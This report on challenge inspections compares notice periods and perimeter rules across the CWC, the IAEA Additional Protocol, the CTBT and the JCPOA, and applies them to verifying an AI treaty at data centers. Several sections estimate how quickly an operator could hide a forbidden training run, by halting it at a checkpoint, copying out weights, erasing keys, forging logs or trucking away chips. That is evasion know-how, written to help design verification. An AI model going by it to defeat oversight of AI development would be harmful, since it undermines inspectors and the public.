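# Notice Periods, Inspector Travel and Perimeter Rules in Challenge Inspections, and What They Would Mean for AI Data Centers

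## What a challenge inspection is and how its clock runs

A challenge inspection is a visit by international inspectors to a site where someone suspects a state of breaking an agreement. The inspected state, which has the site on its territory or under its control, must accept the visit at short notice and outside any routine schedule. Treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons contain provisions of this kind. No such regime exists for artificial intelligence, but researchers are asking whether something similar could work, with data centers as the inspected sites. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari ask what kind of inspection system an AI treaty would need if states agreed to one.

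The arms control agreements that a drafter could copy all give the suspected party some warning, because the inspectors name the site, travel to it and wait at a gate before they enter. They can still find a given piece of evidence if the warning is shorter than the concealment time, which is the time an operator needs to remove, erase or disguise that evidence. A data center operator can stop a computation within minutes, so inspectors could easily miss forbidden computing on a timetable that would let them catch a weapons plant.

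### Routine visits, and why they were not enough

Most inspections are routine, meaning that inspectors visit facilities a state has declared, under standing arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, works mainly this way. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put its workload at roughly 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. Routine inspection can also be continuous. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that came out.

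All this helps against cheating at declared sites but does little about sites a state has kept off its list. *Additional Protocol*, a reference profile from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes how the IAEA learned this. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was found to have built undeclared nuclear facilities. Inspectors at the time had rights only at declared sites, and only in certain areas of them. In 1992 the agency discovered that North Korea had diverted plutonium from a declared reactor and had hidden the work while inspectors were present. A challenge inspection is one answer to cheating at undeclared sites, as in Iraq, because inspectors go where cheating is suspected.

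### Why states insist on a warning

Inspections without any warning would be better for the inspectors, but states have not been willing to accept them for suspected sites. The rules for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, reflect states' concerns about safety and sovereignty. Because a chemical plant can kill a visitor, the inspected state must brief the team on hazards and logistics before anyone goes in. To protect its sovereignty, the inspected state takes the team to the site, chooses the gates, and may take account of its constitutional law on property and on searches and seizures.

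A suspected site may hold secret military equipment or commercial processes that have nothing to do with the accusation, so the CWC lets the inspected state protect them through managed access, which means entry on negotiated terms. The state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computer systems. It may not use these measures to hide a violation, and it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the accusation.

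The agreed terms therefore include time to prepare, and some of the permitted preparation looks a lot like concealment. At a chemical plant, inspectors who face a blank screen lose some information but can still take samples, whereas at a data center the computers are what they came to examine. Copying the CWC list word for word would let the operator switch off much of the evidence, and the only remaining safeguard would be the duty to demonstrate innocence.

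### Four regimes and where they stand in late 2026

The CWC bans chemical weapons. It entered into force in 1997, has 193 member states, and has its own inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its challenge procedure is the most detailed of the four. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, and there has been no public report of a request since. The inspectors still train for one, and the latest exercise described in the update involved 13 of them in Slovakia, using live agents. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports a shortfall of a quarter of the annual budget, and TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December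 1* (2026) quotes the director-general asking all divisions to pause operational activities from December 1. It is unclear whether the pause would delay a challenge inspection, so a state considering a request would be sensible to ask beforehand whether the OPCW can act at once, as the CWC allows.

The IAEA Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state signs with the agency on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement, and it came out of the safeguards failures in Iraq and North Korea. It creates complementary access, the right to visit places beyond those covered by ordinary inspections, to check that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or to resolve an inconsistency in its reports. The protocol was in force for 143 states in October 2024, by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' count. Complementary access is not a challenge inspection in the strict sense, since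 the agency acts on its own initiative and no state has to accuse another. It is also the only one of the four procedures that inspectors use routinely. The protocol is a limited model for AI, because the versions that China and Russia signed allow no physical access to any facility, and the American version excludes activities of direct national security significance. Its short notice times therefore come mostly from dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons, and they are weak evidence of what a great power would accept at its own sensitive sites.

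The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for them, and on-site inspections are meant to resolve cases the sensor data leave uncertain. The treaty has not entered into force. A fact sheet from its preparatory organization, the CTBTO (2026), lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but the treaty needs ratification by 44 particular states, and nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026) notes that Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nobody can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, so the CTBTO holds rehearsals. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the latest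 is planned for 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and some 150 tonnes of equipment. It is only the third on this scale, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. Business Recorder's *Premature end to Iran nuclear deal after reimposed UN sanctions* lists the other parties as China, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and the United States, which withdrew in 2018. The IAEA carried out the inspections, and a special procedure limited disputes over access to suspected undeclared sites to 24 days. Nobody has publicly reported a dispute that lasted the full 24 days. The deal expired on 18 October 2025, and Iran said it was no longer bound by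 it (Oelofse, 2025, *Iran says it's no longer bound by nuclear deal limits*).

The JCPOA's access procedure is gone, though lawyers still argue about how the deal ended. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the older UN resolutions returned on 28 September 2025 at the request of France, Germany and Britain. Russia, China and Iran hold that this request was void and that the UN resolution behind the deal expired three weeks later. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) covers both positions. Iran also signed an Additional Protocol, but it never entered into force. In practice, inspectors have lost most of their access too. According to an IAEA report of November 2026, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, they got into the Bushehr power plant in September and into no other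 facility.

No state has used the CWC's challenge inspection procedure in almost thirty years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that one state accuse another. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the violator, though they don't examine cases to support this. For AI, they would let anomalies in monitoring data trigger an inspection automatically. The OPCW's explanation is that members with suspicions asked for other kinds of mission, and its teams have gone to Syria, Ukraine, Malaysia and elsewhere on an ad hoc basis. These explanations can both be true. In either case, the CWC's time limits were set by negotiation and have never been tested on an unwilling state. An automatic trigger would speed up the accusation but give the inspected state as much warning as before.

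### The stages of an inspection

The CWC rules contain every stage that matters here, in this order:

1. Request. The accusing state writes to the OPCW's director-general and to its Executive Council, a committee of member states. It names the state it wants inspected, the point of entry (the airport or port through which the team must come), the size and type of the site, and the grounds for suspicion. The exact location can follow later.
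2. Notice. The director-general tells the inspected state which site the team will visit. The notice period runs from here.
3. Arrival at the point of entry. The team presents its mandate, and most of the later deadlines start.
4. Transport. The inspected state takes the team to the site.
5. Perimeter. The two sides settle the boundary of the inspection. The accuser's line is the requested perimeter, the inspected state may offer an alternative perimeter, and the line that ends up governing the visit is the final perimeter.
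6. Exit monitoring. Someone records, and sometimes checks, what leaves the site. The inspected state begins this on its own while the team may still be on the way, and the inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter.
7. Entry. The team goes inside under managed access, at the latest by the entry deadline.
8. Departure. The inspection may last 84 hours, or longer if the inspected state agrees. The team then leaves the country and owes a preliminary report within 72 hours of getting back to its office.

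In practice the middle stages overlap, since the two sides can still be arguing about the perimeter while the team films the exits there. Other regimes drop or add stages. IAEA inspectors may already be on a site for a routine visit when they ask to see another building there, so nobody has to travel. A CTBT inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's Executive Council, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. An AI inspection would probably need a preservation duty, which the CWC list lacks. This is an obligation to keep records and equipment unchanged from the moment of the request.

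### Why the headline figures do not compare

People tend to sum up each regime in one number. The numbers measure different things.

| Regime | Headline figure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | 12 hours | the inspected state learns the location | the team is due at the point of entry | minimum |
| Additional Protocol | 24 hours in most cases | the IAEA gives notice | inspectors get access to the place | minimum |
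| CTBT | 6 days | a state files its request | the team arrives | maximum |
| JCPOA (expired) | 24 days | the IAEA asks for access | Iran has to let inspectors in | maximum |

The CWC's 12-hour notice period covers only the time until the team reaches an airport, while the Additional Protocol's 24 hours cover the time until IAEA inspectors reach the building. Under the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, an inspected state that contests the perimeter and uses all the time allowed can delay entry until 108 hours after the team reaches the airport. With 12 hours' notice, that is 120 hours, or five days, after the state is notified.

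The last column, which shows whether each period is a minimum or a maximum, matters just as much. A minimum protects the inspected state by guaranteeing it at least 12 or 24 hours' notice, while a maximum protects the inspectors by limiting how long the state can stall. A regime needs both. Comparing the CWC's minimum with the JCPOA's maximum makes the JCPOA look much slower than it is and the CWC quicker.

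The useful measure of a timetable is the time between when the operator could first know that inspectors are coming and when the inspectors can see, measure or seal the evidence. This interval can start before the formal notice. Under the CWC, the Executive Council receives a request that names the country, possibly before anyone has named the site. A government with an ally on the Council could hear of the request and warn several sites at once. A leak is even more likely if members must vote on the request, as under the CTBT. The interval can also end before inspectors enter the site, if they can learn something at the perimeter. CWC inspectors may take air and soil samples there as soon as they arrive, but it is not clear what the equivalent would be outside a data center.

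### What inspectors would be looking for in AI

An AI data center is one or more buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips, along with the power supply, cooling and fast cabling that let the chips work together on one problem. Chips linked this way form a cluster. The same cluster can do many jobs, and a visitor can learn little from the hardware about which job it did last week.

An inspector would be most interested in a training run, the computation that produces or improves an AI model. During a run, the chips process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large model has many billions of weights. A big run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of the hardware will fail in that time. As an ordinary precaution, operators save checkpoints at intervals, which are copies of the partly trained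 model from which training can resume. Checkpoints also make a run easy to interrupt. An operator who hears of an inspection can halt the run, losing only the work done since the last checkpoint, switch the chips to something harmless, and resume training after the inspectors leave, perhaps in a different building.

An agreement on AI could forbid undeclared clusters, so that any large group of AI chips missing from a state's declaration would be a violation, whatever it was computing. This rule is the closest to older arms control, because inspectors find a physical object and compare it with a list. The agreement could instead forbid undeclared training runs, or runs above a certain size, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations. The chips themselves would then be legal and only their use could be a violation, so inspectors would depend on logs, checkpoints and other records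 of past work.

It could also forbid particular models, such as any with a specified dangerous ability. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see the main weakness of the arms control analogy in roughly this area. Sarin has no civilian use, they point out, but the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of testing whether a substance is present. This objection applies fully to a ban on particular models, but much less to a ban on undeclared clusters, where nobody has to judge capabilities. A banned model is a file that the operator can delete or copy to another country, and an inspector who found it would still have to work out what it can do.

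## How long evidence lasts once an operator is warned

Anyone drafting an inspection timetable should first estimate how long an operator would need to remove the evidence. Twelve hours' notice does little harm if removal takes a week, but it defeats the inspection if removal takes a minute.

For most evidence, the estimated survival time after a warning is the time the operator needs to prepare, plus the amount of evidence divided by the rate of removal. An operator who plans to cheat can write the deletion scripts and hire the trucks months ahead, so it is safest to assume that preparation takes no time. This estimate covers only evidence on the site, and copies and side effects can survive elsewhere. A few kinds of evidence also decay whether or not anyone touches them.

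### Chemical and nuclear traces

Nerve agents break down in soil and water, but the compounds they leave behind can last for years. VX and most related agents end up as methylphosphonic acid, according to *Evaluation of the Potential of High-Performance Liquid Chromatography–Inductively Coupled Plasma–Mass Spectrometry*. Such compounds hardly evaporate, and an inspector who finds them can conclude that someone very probably used a nerve agent.

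Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993) reports a case in which traces of chemical weapons lasted almost four years. Iraqi aircraft bombed the Kurdish village of Birjinni in August 1988. In June 1992, a forensic team collected soil from four bomb craters and sent it to Porton Down, a British defence laboratory. The chemists found mustard gas or its breakdown products in two craters and breakdown products of sarin in the other two, including a compound that only sarin produces. They found nothing in samples from the victims' graves, though they had only about three grams of clothing to test. They also warned that the method works only where the original contamination was heavy.

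Later studies support that warning. Ala'Aldeen (2005), in *Long term hazards of chemical weapon agents*, tested farmland in Iraqi Kurdistan and concluded that natural processes clear the chemicals from soil unless they sit in hard or protected niches. At Sardasht, an Iranian town attacked during the Iran-Iraq war, Vaezihir, Pirkhezranian and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of long-term hazards of chemical weapon agents in the environment*, found no traces in soil or water, but did find breakdown products of blister agents in barley and in wood from a house that had come under attack. An inspector who knows where to look may therefore still find evidence years later.

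All of these are places where someone used chemical weapons. The operator of a production plant knows where the contamination is and can scrub the floor or cut out the pipes, so concealment probably takes less time there. It still requires physical work on every drain and joint.

Uranium dust is at least as hard to remove. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for microscopic particles and measure how enriched the uranium is. Uranium hardly decays on a human timescale, so an operator has to remove the particles physically. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for several months while it refurbished the building, yet the samples they later took still contained particles of enriched uranium. This suggests that months of building work may not be enough to remove the evidence, though one case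 can't establish how long concealment takes.

Radioactive gases, by contrast, decay at a known rate. An underground nuclear explosion produces xenon-133 and argon-37. *Evaluation of subsurface transport processes of delayed gas signatures* (Carrigan, Sun and Antoun, 2022) gives their half-lives as 5.24 days and 34.95 days. The share left after *t* days is ½ raised to the power of *t* divided by the half-life, so 45% of the xenon-133 remains after six days.

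| Days since the explosion | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45% | 89% |
| 30 | 2% | 55% |
| 90 | 0.0007% | 17% |

The CTBT's six-day limit runs from the request, but the evidence starts to decay at the explosion, so inspectors will have lost more of it than the first row suggests.

The gas also has to reach the surface before anyone can sample it. Carrigan, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions*, tested this at an old American test site. A 1989 explosion there, 600 meters down, had left a column of rubble whose top was 200 meters below ground. In 2012 the team pumped a tracer gas into the rubble for ten days at slightly raised pressure, to imitate the pressure from an explosion's heat. The tracer reached the surface in under two days. In the team's model of the site, gas drawn up through cracks only by drops in air pressure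 would have taken months. The researchers advise starting an inspection as soon as possible, when the signal is strongest, but they also cite an earlier model in which xenon-133 stays detectable for inspections that begin several months after the test. Both can be true because a detector can pick up a very small remnant.

A state that has carried out an underground nuclear test can't change how fast the radioactive gas decays, and it would struggle to intercept gas that seeps out of fractured rock over a wide area. Inspectors who arrive late lose part of the signal at a rate they can calculate in advance, so treaty drafters can use the half-lives to set a deadline for arrival.

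### Estimates for a data center

The operator decides how long nearly all the evidence at a data center lasts, because it does not decay at a fixed rate as radioactive material does. The estimates in the next table are for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip) training a model with one trillion weights, where the operator has prepared for an inspection. The removal rates for hardware are illustrative assumptions, and a drafter would need to replace them with measurements from real sites.

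| Evidence | Time a prepared operator needs | Traces that may remain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Running computation | Seconds to minutes | Checkpoints, logs, power records |
| Model weights | 160 seconds to copy out, seconds to erase | Copies at other sites or with staff |
| Checkpoint with full training state | 21 minutes to copy out, seconds to erase | Backups, older checkpoints, spare keys |
| Logs | Minutes to delete, much longer to forge well | Records of customers and suppliers |
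| Chips and racks | 3 to 11 hours for 5,000 chips, 2 to 9 days for 100,000 | Purchase and shipping records, cooling pipes, power supply |
| Cabling | About 33 hours to unplug | Switches, cable trays, purchase orders |
| Utility bills | No fixed time, since the power company has its own copy | Grid and fuel records |
| Staff memory | Years, but hours to send the staff away | Payrolls, private messages, former employees |

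The operator of a large site would need days to hide an undeclared cluster, but only minutes to hide most of the evidence of an undeclared training run or a banned model. Inspectors travelling by air could not arrive within minutes, so an agreement on runs or models would have to rely on what is listed in the right-hand column or on recording equipment already in place.

### Halting a run and moving the model

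Large training runs often stop and restart for ordinary reasons. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, many of them caused by hardware faults, and the rest were planned stops for maintenance and updates. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. An operator who halts a run because inspectors are coming uses the same procedure as one who halts it to replace a broken chip, so an interruption in the logs is weak evidence that the operator was reacting to the inspection.

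If we assume the operator saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a halt loses at most half an hour of work, or about 0.03% of a 60-day run. With a few minutes' warning, the operator can save a fresh checkpoint first and lose almost nothing. Pausing for an 84-hour inspection, as under the CWC, would cause a longer delay, about 6% of a 60-day run, but that would hardly deter a state willing to break a treaty.

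The contents of the chips' working memory are lost too. This memory is volatile, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off, according to *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the American standards institute NIST's draft guidance on erasing data. The operator doesn't have to cut the power, because the next job overwrites the memory. A sudden drop in electricity use might show on a meter, but an operator who switches straight to harmless work can avoid most of that drop.

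The operator will normally want to keep the model, so it has to copy the files out before erasing them. A model with one trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 billion bits a second can transfer that in 160 seconds.

Resuming training takes more data than running the finished model. A common setup stores about 16 bytes per weight during training: the weight itself, a more precise copy of it, the latest correction, and two running averages used to compute later corrections. On that assumption, the full training state is 16 TB, which the same link can carry in about 21 minutes.

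| Link speed | Weights only (2 TB) | Full training state (16 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 21 minutes |
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds | 5 minutes |

These times assume that the link carries nothing else and that the storage at both ends keeps up. At half the speed, the times double, which would matter only on the slowest link. A sensible operator would also have copied most checkpoints to another site as a routine backup, leaving only the newest one to send, or none.

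Once a copy of a model's weights exists somewhere else, inspectors can do little about it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring AI chips, concedes that people can copy a finished model's weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. Shavit therefore concentrates on detecting training, which leaves a much larger physical footprint.

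### Erasing what stays behind

Deleting a file often removes only the pointers to it and leaves the data on the drive, according to *Media Sanitization*, a guide from the storage industry association SNIA. A careful operator would overwrite a magnetic hard drive, which makes recovery very difficult. Assuming a 20 TB drive that writes 250 megabytes a second, this takes about 22 hours, and a thousand such drives would take no longer if they all ran at once. Ordinary write commands can't reach the spare areas of a flash drive, but the drive's controller can clear every block, which SNIA says takes seconds to minutes for a whole drive.

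Cryptographic erasure is faster still. The drive encrypts all data as it arrives, making it unreadable without a secret key. To erase the drive, the operator destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. NIST says this takes "a fraction of a second", however large the drive. Anyone trying to recover the data would then have to break the encryption.

Under the July 2025 draft, the method can be trusted only if the operator encrypted the data before storing them, knows where the drive keeps the key, and destroys every copy of it. If a backup of the key exists, or a third party holds a copy in escrow, someone may still recover all the data. The final version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), came out in September 2025 and replaced guidance from 2014. According to NIST (2025), it widens the range of keys suitable for the method and clarifies when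 an organization may rely on keys managed outside the drive.

NIST wrote this guidance for organizations that want to protect their secrets when they discard a drive. Someone hiding a forbidden training run wants the same result and can meet the conditions by encrypting the run from its first day and allowing only one copy of the key. The draft also describes drives that use different keys for different partitions, so an operator could destroy the records of one run and hand over the rest of the drive intact. NIST is wary of this because software may have moved some of the data outside the partition, where an inspector might find it.

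Finding every copy of the evidence is much harder for the operator than erasing any one of them. A company that has spent heavily on a training run wants backups in several places, and each backup is another copy to find. After a successful erasure, inspectors would see drives full of apparent noise, which is also how an encrypted drive looks without its key. To prove that the operator had destroyed something, they would need to know what should have been on the drives.

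An operator can delete logs as quickly as checkpoints, but a gap would be conspicuous, so the operator may prefer to forge the logs. Forging takes longer because the job scheduler, network switches, cooling system and billing department all keep records of the same weeks, and a false version of one has to match the others. An operator that kept false logs from the start would need no time to falsify them after a warning, so a short notice period would not help.

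Shavit's proposal is meant to address this by putting some of the records outside the operator's control. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. The operator would also have to keep a transcript of each training run, including the data and the intermediate checkpoints, and show that the training it describes would have produced the snapshots. Inspectors could then check the past few months of training by examining only a random sample of the chips.

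Suppose 10,000 out of 100,000 chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of those 10,000 has a snapshot the operator can't erase. A random sample of 44 chips has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the operator has time to remove 9,000, leaving 1,000 among 91,000, the inspectors need to sample about 417 chips for the same chance, which is still feasible. To hide the run, the operator would have to remove nearly all of the chips involved, which would take as long as moving the hardware.

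It is too early to write a timetable that depends on such snapshots. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine security features on chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. They think any of these could eventually verify compliance, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack. Until there is substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around them.

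### Moving the hardware

Chips last longer than any other evidence on the site because they are heavy and numerous. At 72 to a rack, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,389 racks. Assuming a full rack weighs 1.4 tonnes, in line with current liquid-cooled models, the cluster weighs about 1,900 tonnes without its cooling plant. A truck that carries ten racks at a time would need 139 trips to remove them all.

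We can only guess how fast a crew can clear a rack. The crew has to shut the rack down, drain the coolant, disconnect power and network, and roll the rack to a loading dock. The slow case has 20 crews that each need three hours per rack, and the fast case has 50 crews that each need two. In both cases, crews work around the clock.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Racks moved per day | 160 | 600 |
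| Truckloads per day | 16 | 60 |
| Time for 5,000 chips (70 racks) | 10.5 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Time for 100,000 chips (1,389 racks) | 8.7 days | 2.3 days |

An operator could also leave the racks standing and remove only the trays that hold the chips. With four chips to a tray, there are 25,000 trays. If two people need ten minutes for each tray, 100 pairs would finish in about 42 hours, slightly faster than the fast case for whole racks. An operator probably could not empty a site of this size overnight.

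Smaller sites are a bigger worry. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that distributed training, in which separate data centers work on one model, could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips do a large run together. Each group would fit in 70 racks, which the operator could clear within a working day. A drafter who considers only giant data centers will therefore set a notice period too long to catch the cheating that is most likely under a ban.

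Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that the chips stay there. Removing chips from those sites would be pointless because the cameras would record it. Cameras can't help at undeclared sites, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centers. If the manufacturer's records show that a country received 100,000 chips and inspectors can find only 80,000, the missing 20,000 are evidence no matter where they were moved. This method is weakest for chips that nobody tracked. According to Shavit, hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation in 2023, many of them without suitable security features and perhaps impossible for governments to locate. The industry has sold many more since.

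An operator who removes the chips from a hall still can't truck away the pipes that cooled them or a power grid connection large enough for 100,000 chips. Inspectors who found these would have good reason to think that a cluster had been there, but they wouldn't know what it had computed.

Cabling matters most under a rule that limits how chips may be connected. Scher and Thiergart favor a rule that would let small groups of chips, 128 in their example, exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. Such a group could answer users' questions but couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. An operator breaking the rule would want to remove the extra cables before inspectors arrived. If the site has 100,000 chips with one outside cable each, and each cable takes two minutes to remove, 100 technicians would need about 33 hours. Unlike the chips,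 the cables are cheap and easy to replace, so the operator could restore the connections after the visit. The switches would be harder to explain, because an operator would have little reason to buy 100,000 fast ports and leave them empty.

### Evidence in other people's hands

However much warning an operator gets, it can shred only its own electricity bills, and it needs the power company's help to change the company's copies. Assuming each chip uses 2 kilowatts including cooling, the cluster draws 200 megawatts, or 4.8 gigawatt-hours a day, and a 60-day run uses about 288 gigawatt-hours. In many countries the state owns the power company or can give it orders, so these records are good evidence against a private firm that is deceiving its government but much weaker evidence against the government itself. Inspectors also can't use them to tell a forbidden run from a permitted one of the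 same size. Purchase orders, shipping papers and service contracts have the same limits, although the inspected state doesn't control copies held by a foreign supplier.

People remember their work for years, but researchers disagree about how much inspectors can rely on those memories. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective across a wide range of claims, and note strong precedents. Baker and colleagues consider these methods simple and almost ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. Their caution seems right when a state is cheating, since it can threaten witnesses or their families. It can also choose a small, loyal team, though a run on 100,000 chips needs technicians as well as researchers, and some of them will have left for other jobs before anyone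 requests an inspection.

A government could also put witnesses such as the main engineers on a plane within hours of a warning, well before a foreign team landed. Inspectors would need a staff list from before the request, such as payroll or door-access records, to see who is missing.

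## Setting the notice period

If a government can fly its engineers out within hours, every extra hour of notice helps it hide something. The IAEA's complementary access provides the best evidence of how short notice can be, because inspectors use it regularly at working sites. Its notice periods are set in Article 4 of the Model Additional Protocol, the template for the protocols states sign.

### Twenty-four hours, two hours or less

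The IAEA normally has to give at least 24 hours' notice before its inspectors arrive at the place they want to see, even if the state never declared it. Military facilities are not exempt, as Kerr and Nikitin (2017) point out in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a memo for the US Congress.

The minimum notice drops to two hours if inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, in which they compare a facility with the plans the state submitted. They can then ask to see any other place on the site, meaning the whole area the state has marked out around the facility. In exceptional circumstances they can give less than two hours' notice. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) describes a case at a research reactor. At the opening meeting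 on the second day of a design check, an inspector handed over a letter and asked for access, on two hours' notice, to the buildings where the site treated and stored its waste.

The two-hour rule addresses a failure in Iraq. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) write in the first volume of their history of the protocol that some of Iraq's secret work went on in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting. The inspectors had no right to check the neighboring buildings.

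| Type of visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Routine inspection, most facilities | 1 week |
| Routine inspection of plutonium or of uranium enriched above 5%, except at reactors | 24 hours |
| A portion of routine inspections | None |
| Complementary access, general rule | 24 hours |
| Complementary access where inspectors are already on the site | 2 hours |
| The same, in exceptional circumstances | Less than 2 hours |

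### How the negotiators arrived at these figures

A committee of IAEA member states negotiated the protocol between July 1996 and April 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), the second volume of the history, reconstructs the debate from the committee's records. The IAEA's staff had proposed 24 hours' notice as the general rule and none for inspectors already on a site.

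Most of the objections were practical. The officials who escort inspectors may not have access to every building on a site, particularly those that contain no nuclear material. Belgium wanted 24 hours in all cases to avoid confusion. Argentina warned that getting into private property could take longer than that. Algeria proposed 36 hours, and Egypt and Syria wanted at least 48. Near the end of the talks, Syria and Saudi Arabia were still asking for 48 or 72 hours, because entry procedures for inspectors and their equipment differ from country to country.

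The 24-hour rule comes largely from the standard safeguards agreement of 1972, which already let the IAEA inspect the most sensitive material on 24 hours' notice. The chairman pointed to that agreement when he refused to reopen the rule. A longer period would have given inspectors less power under the new protocol than they had under the old agreement.

The committee had better evidence for the two-hour rule. The IAEA's staff reported that two hours had been the longest notice they needed on a site during field trials, and that in 34 of 35 cases the inspectors got in within 15 minutes. The United States added that the agency already gave about two hours' notice of inspections it called unannounced. The staff also argued that an inspector who asks what is behind a door in the control room should not have to wait a day to find out, though a neighboring building not in daily use might reasonably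 need some notice. Germany proposed two hours "or even less", Australia wanted a two-hour minimum, and Japan suggested the final wording, which keeps that minimum but allows exceptions.

Delegates then argued about which circumstances would count as exceptional. Japan had in mind a "hot pursuit", or a clear and present danger such as the one in Iraq. Korea wanted a very strict reading. The staff thought a full definition was impossible and wanted to cover the ordinary case of an inspector who sees something puzzling and asks for an explanation. The protocol does not define the term, and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the IAEA alone decides which circumstances qualify. The agency's guide gives the example of a shipment that would leave the site in less than two hours. At a data center, inspectors who saw technicians pulling drives out of a rack would have an equally good reason not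 to wait.

In this account, the delegates argued mainly about how fast a cooperative state could provide an escort and open the site. Australia came closest to addressing concealment when it proposed shorter notice wherever 24 hours would "prejudice the purpose" of the visit, but nobody seems to have estimated how long a violator would need to hide evidence. The field trials don't show this either, since the hosts had presumably agreed to help. A drafter who copies the 24-hour period therefore has good evidence that most states can organize a visit in that time, but no evidence that the visit would detect a violation.

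The 15-minute result is still encouraging for AI. Large data centers have security staff on duty day and night who can usually open any hall. If a nuclear site can get inspectors into an unplanned building within 15 minutes, a declared data center probably can too. That would be quick enough for inspectors to count chips and look at cabling, but an operator can halt a training run and destroy an encryption key in much less time.

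### Written reasons, working hours and the chance to explain

The IAEA must give written notice, with its reasons for the visit and a list of planned activities. Britain worried that a state might dispute the reasons to delay access beyond the notice period. A violator could also learn from detailed reasons what to hide. The letter at the research reactor avoided detail by giving a very general purpose, to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities, and a short list of activities: looking around, taking photographs and interviewing staff. A notice to a data center should be just as general. If it specified a particular run or a range of dates, the operator would know which logs to delete.

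Inspectors can enter only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, according to the State Department's article-by-article analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). This can make the actual notice much longer than 24 hours. Suppose a site works from 9 to 5 on weekdays. If the notice arrives at 10 on Monday morning, the inspectors can enter at 10 on Tuesday. If it arrives at 4 on Friday afternoon, the 24 hours end on Saturday and the inspectors have to wait until 9 on Monday morning, 65 hours after the notice arrived.

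The time of day when a notice arrives also matters to honest operators. The IAEA once sent a 24-hour notice for a shut-down power plant toward the end of the working day, when all the staff had gone home. The state and the agency then agreed that notices for such sites would go out early in the day. Training runs continue overnight, so an AI agreement could define working hours as any time the chips are switched on.

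State officials may escort the inspectors, provided the officials don't delay them. Even 24 hours' notice can be too short for remote places. The guide mentions a uranium mine more than 100 kilometers from the nearest town, where the IAEA usually gives longer notice so that the state can charter a plane and find four-wheel-drive vehicles. Some data centers are remote too, but they generally have road access because they need a large power supply and a permanent staff.

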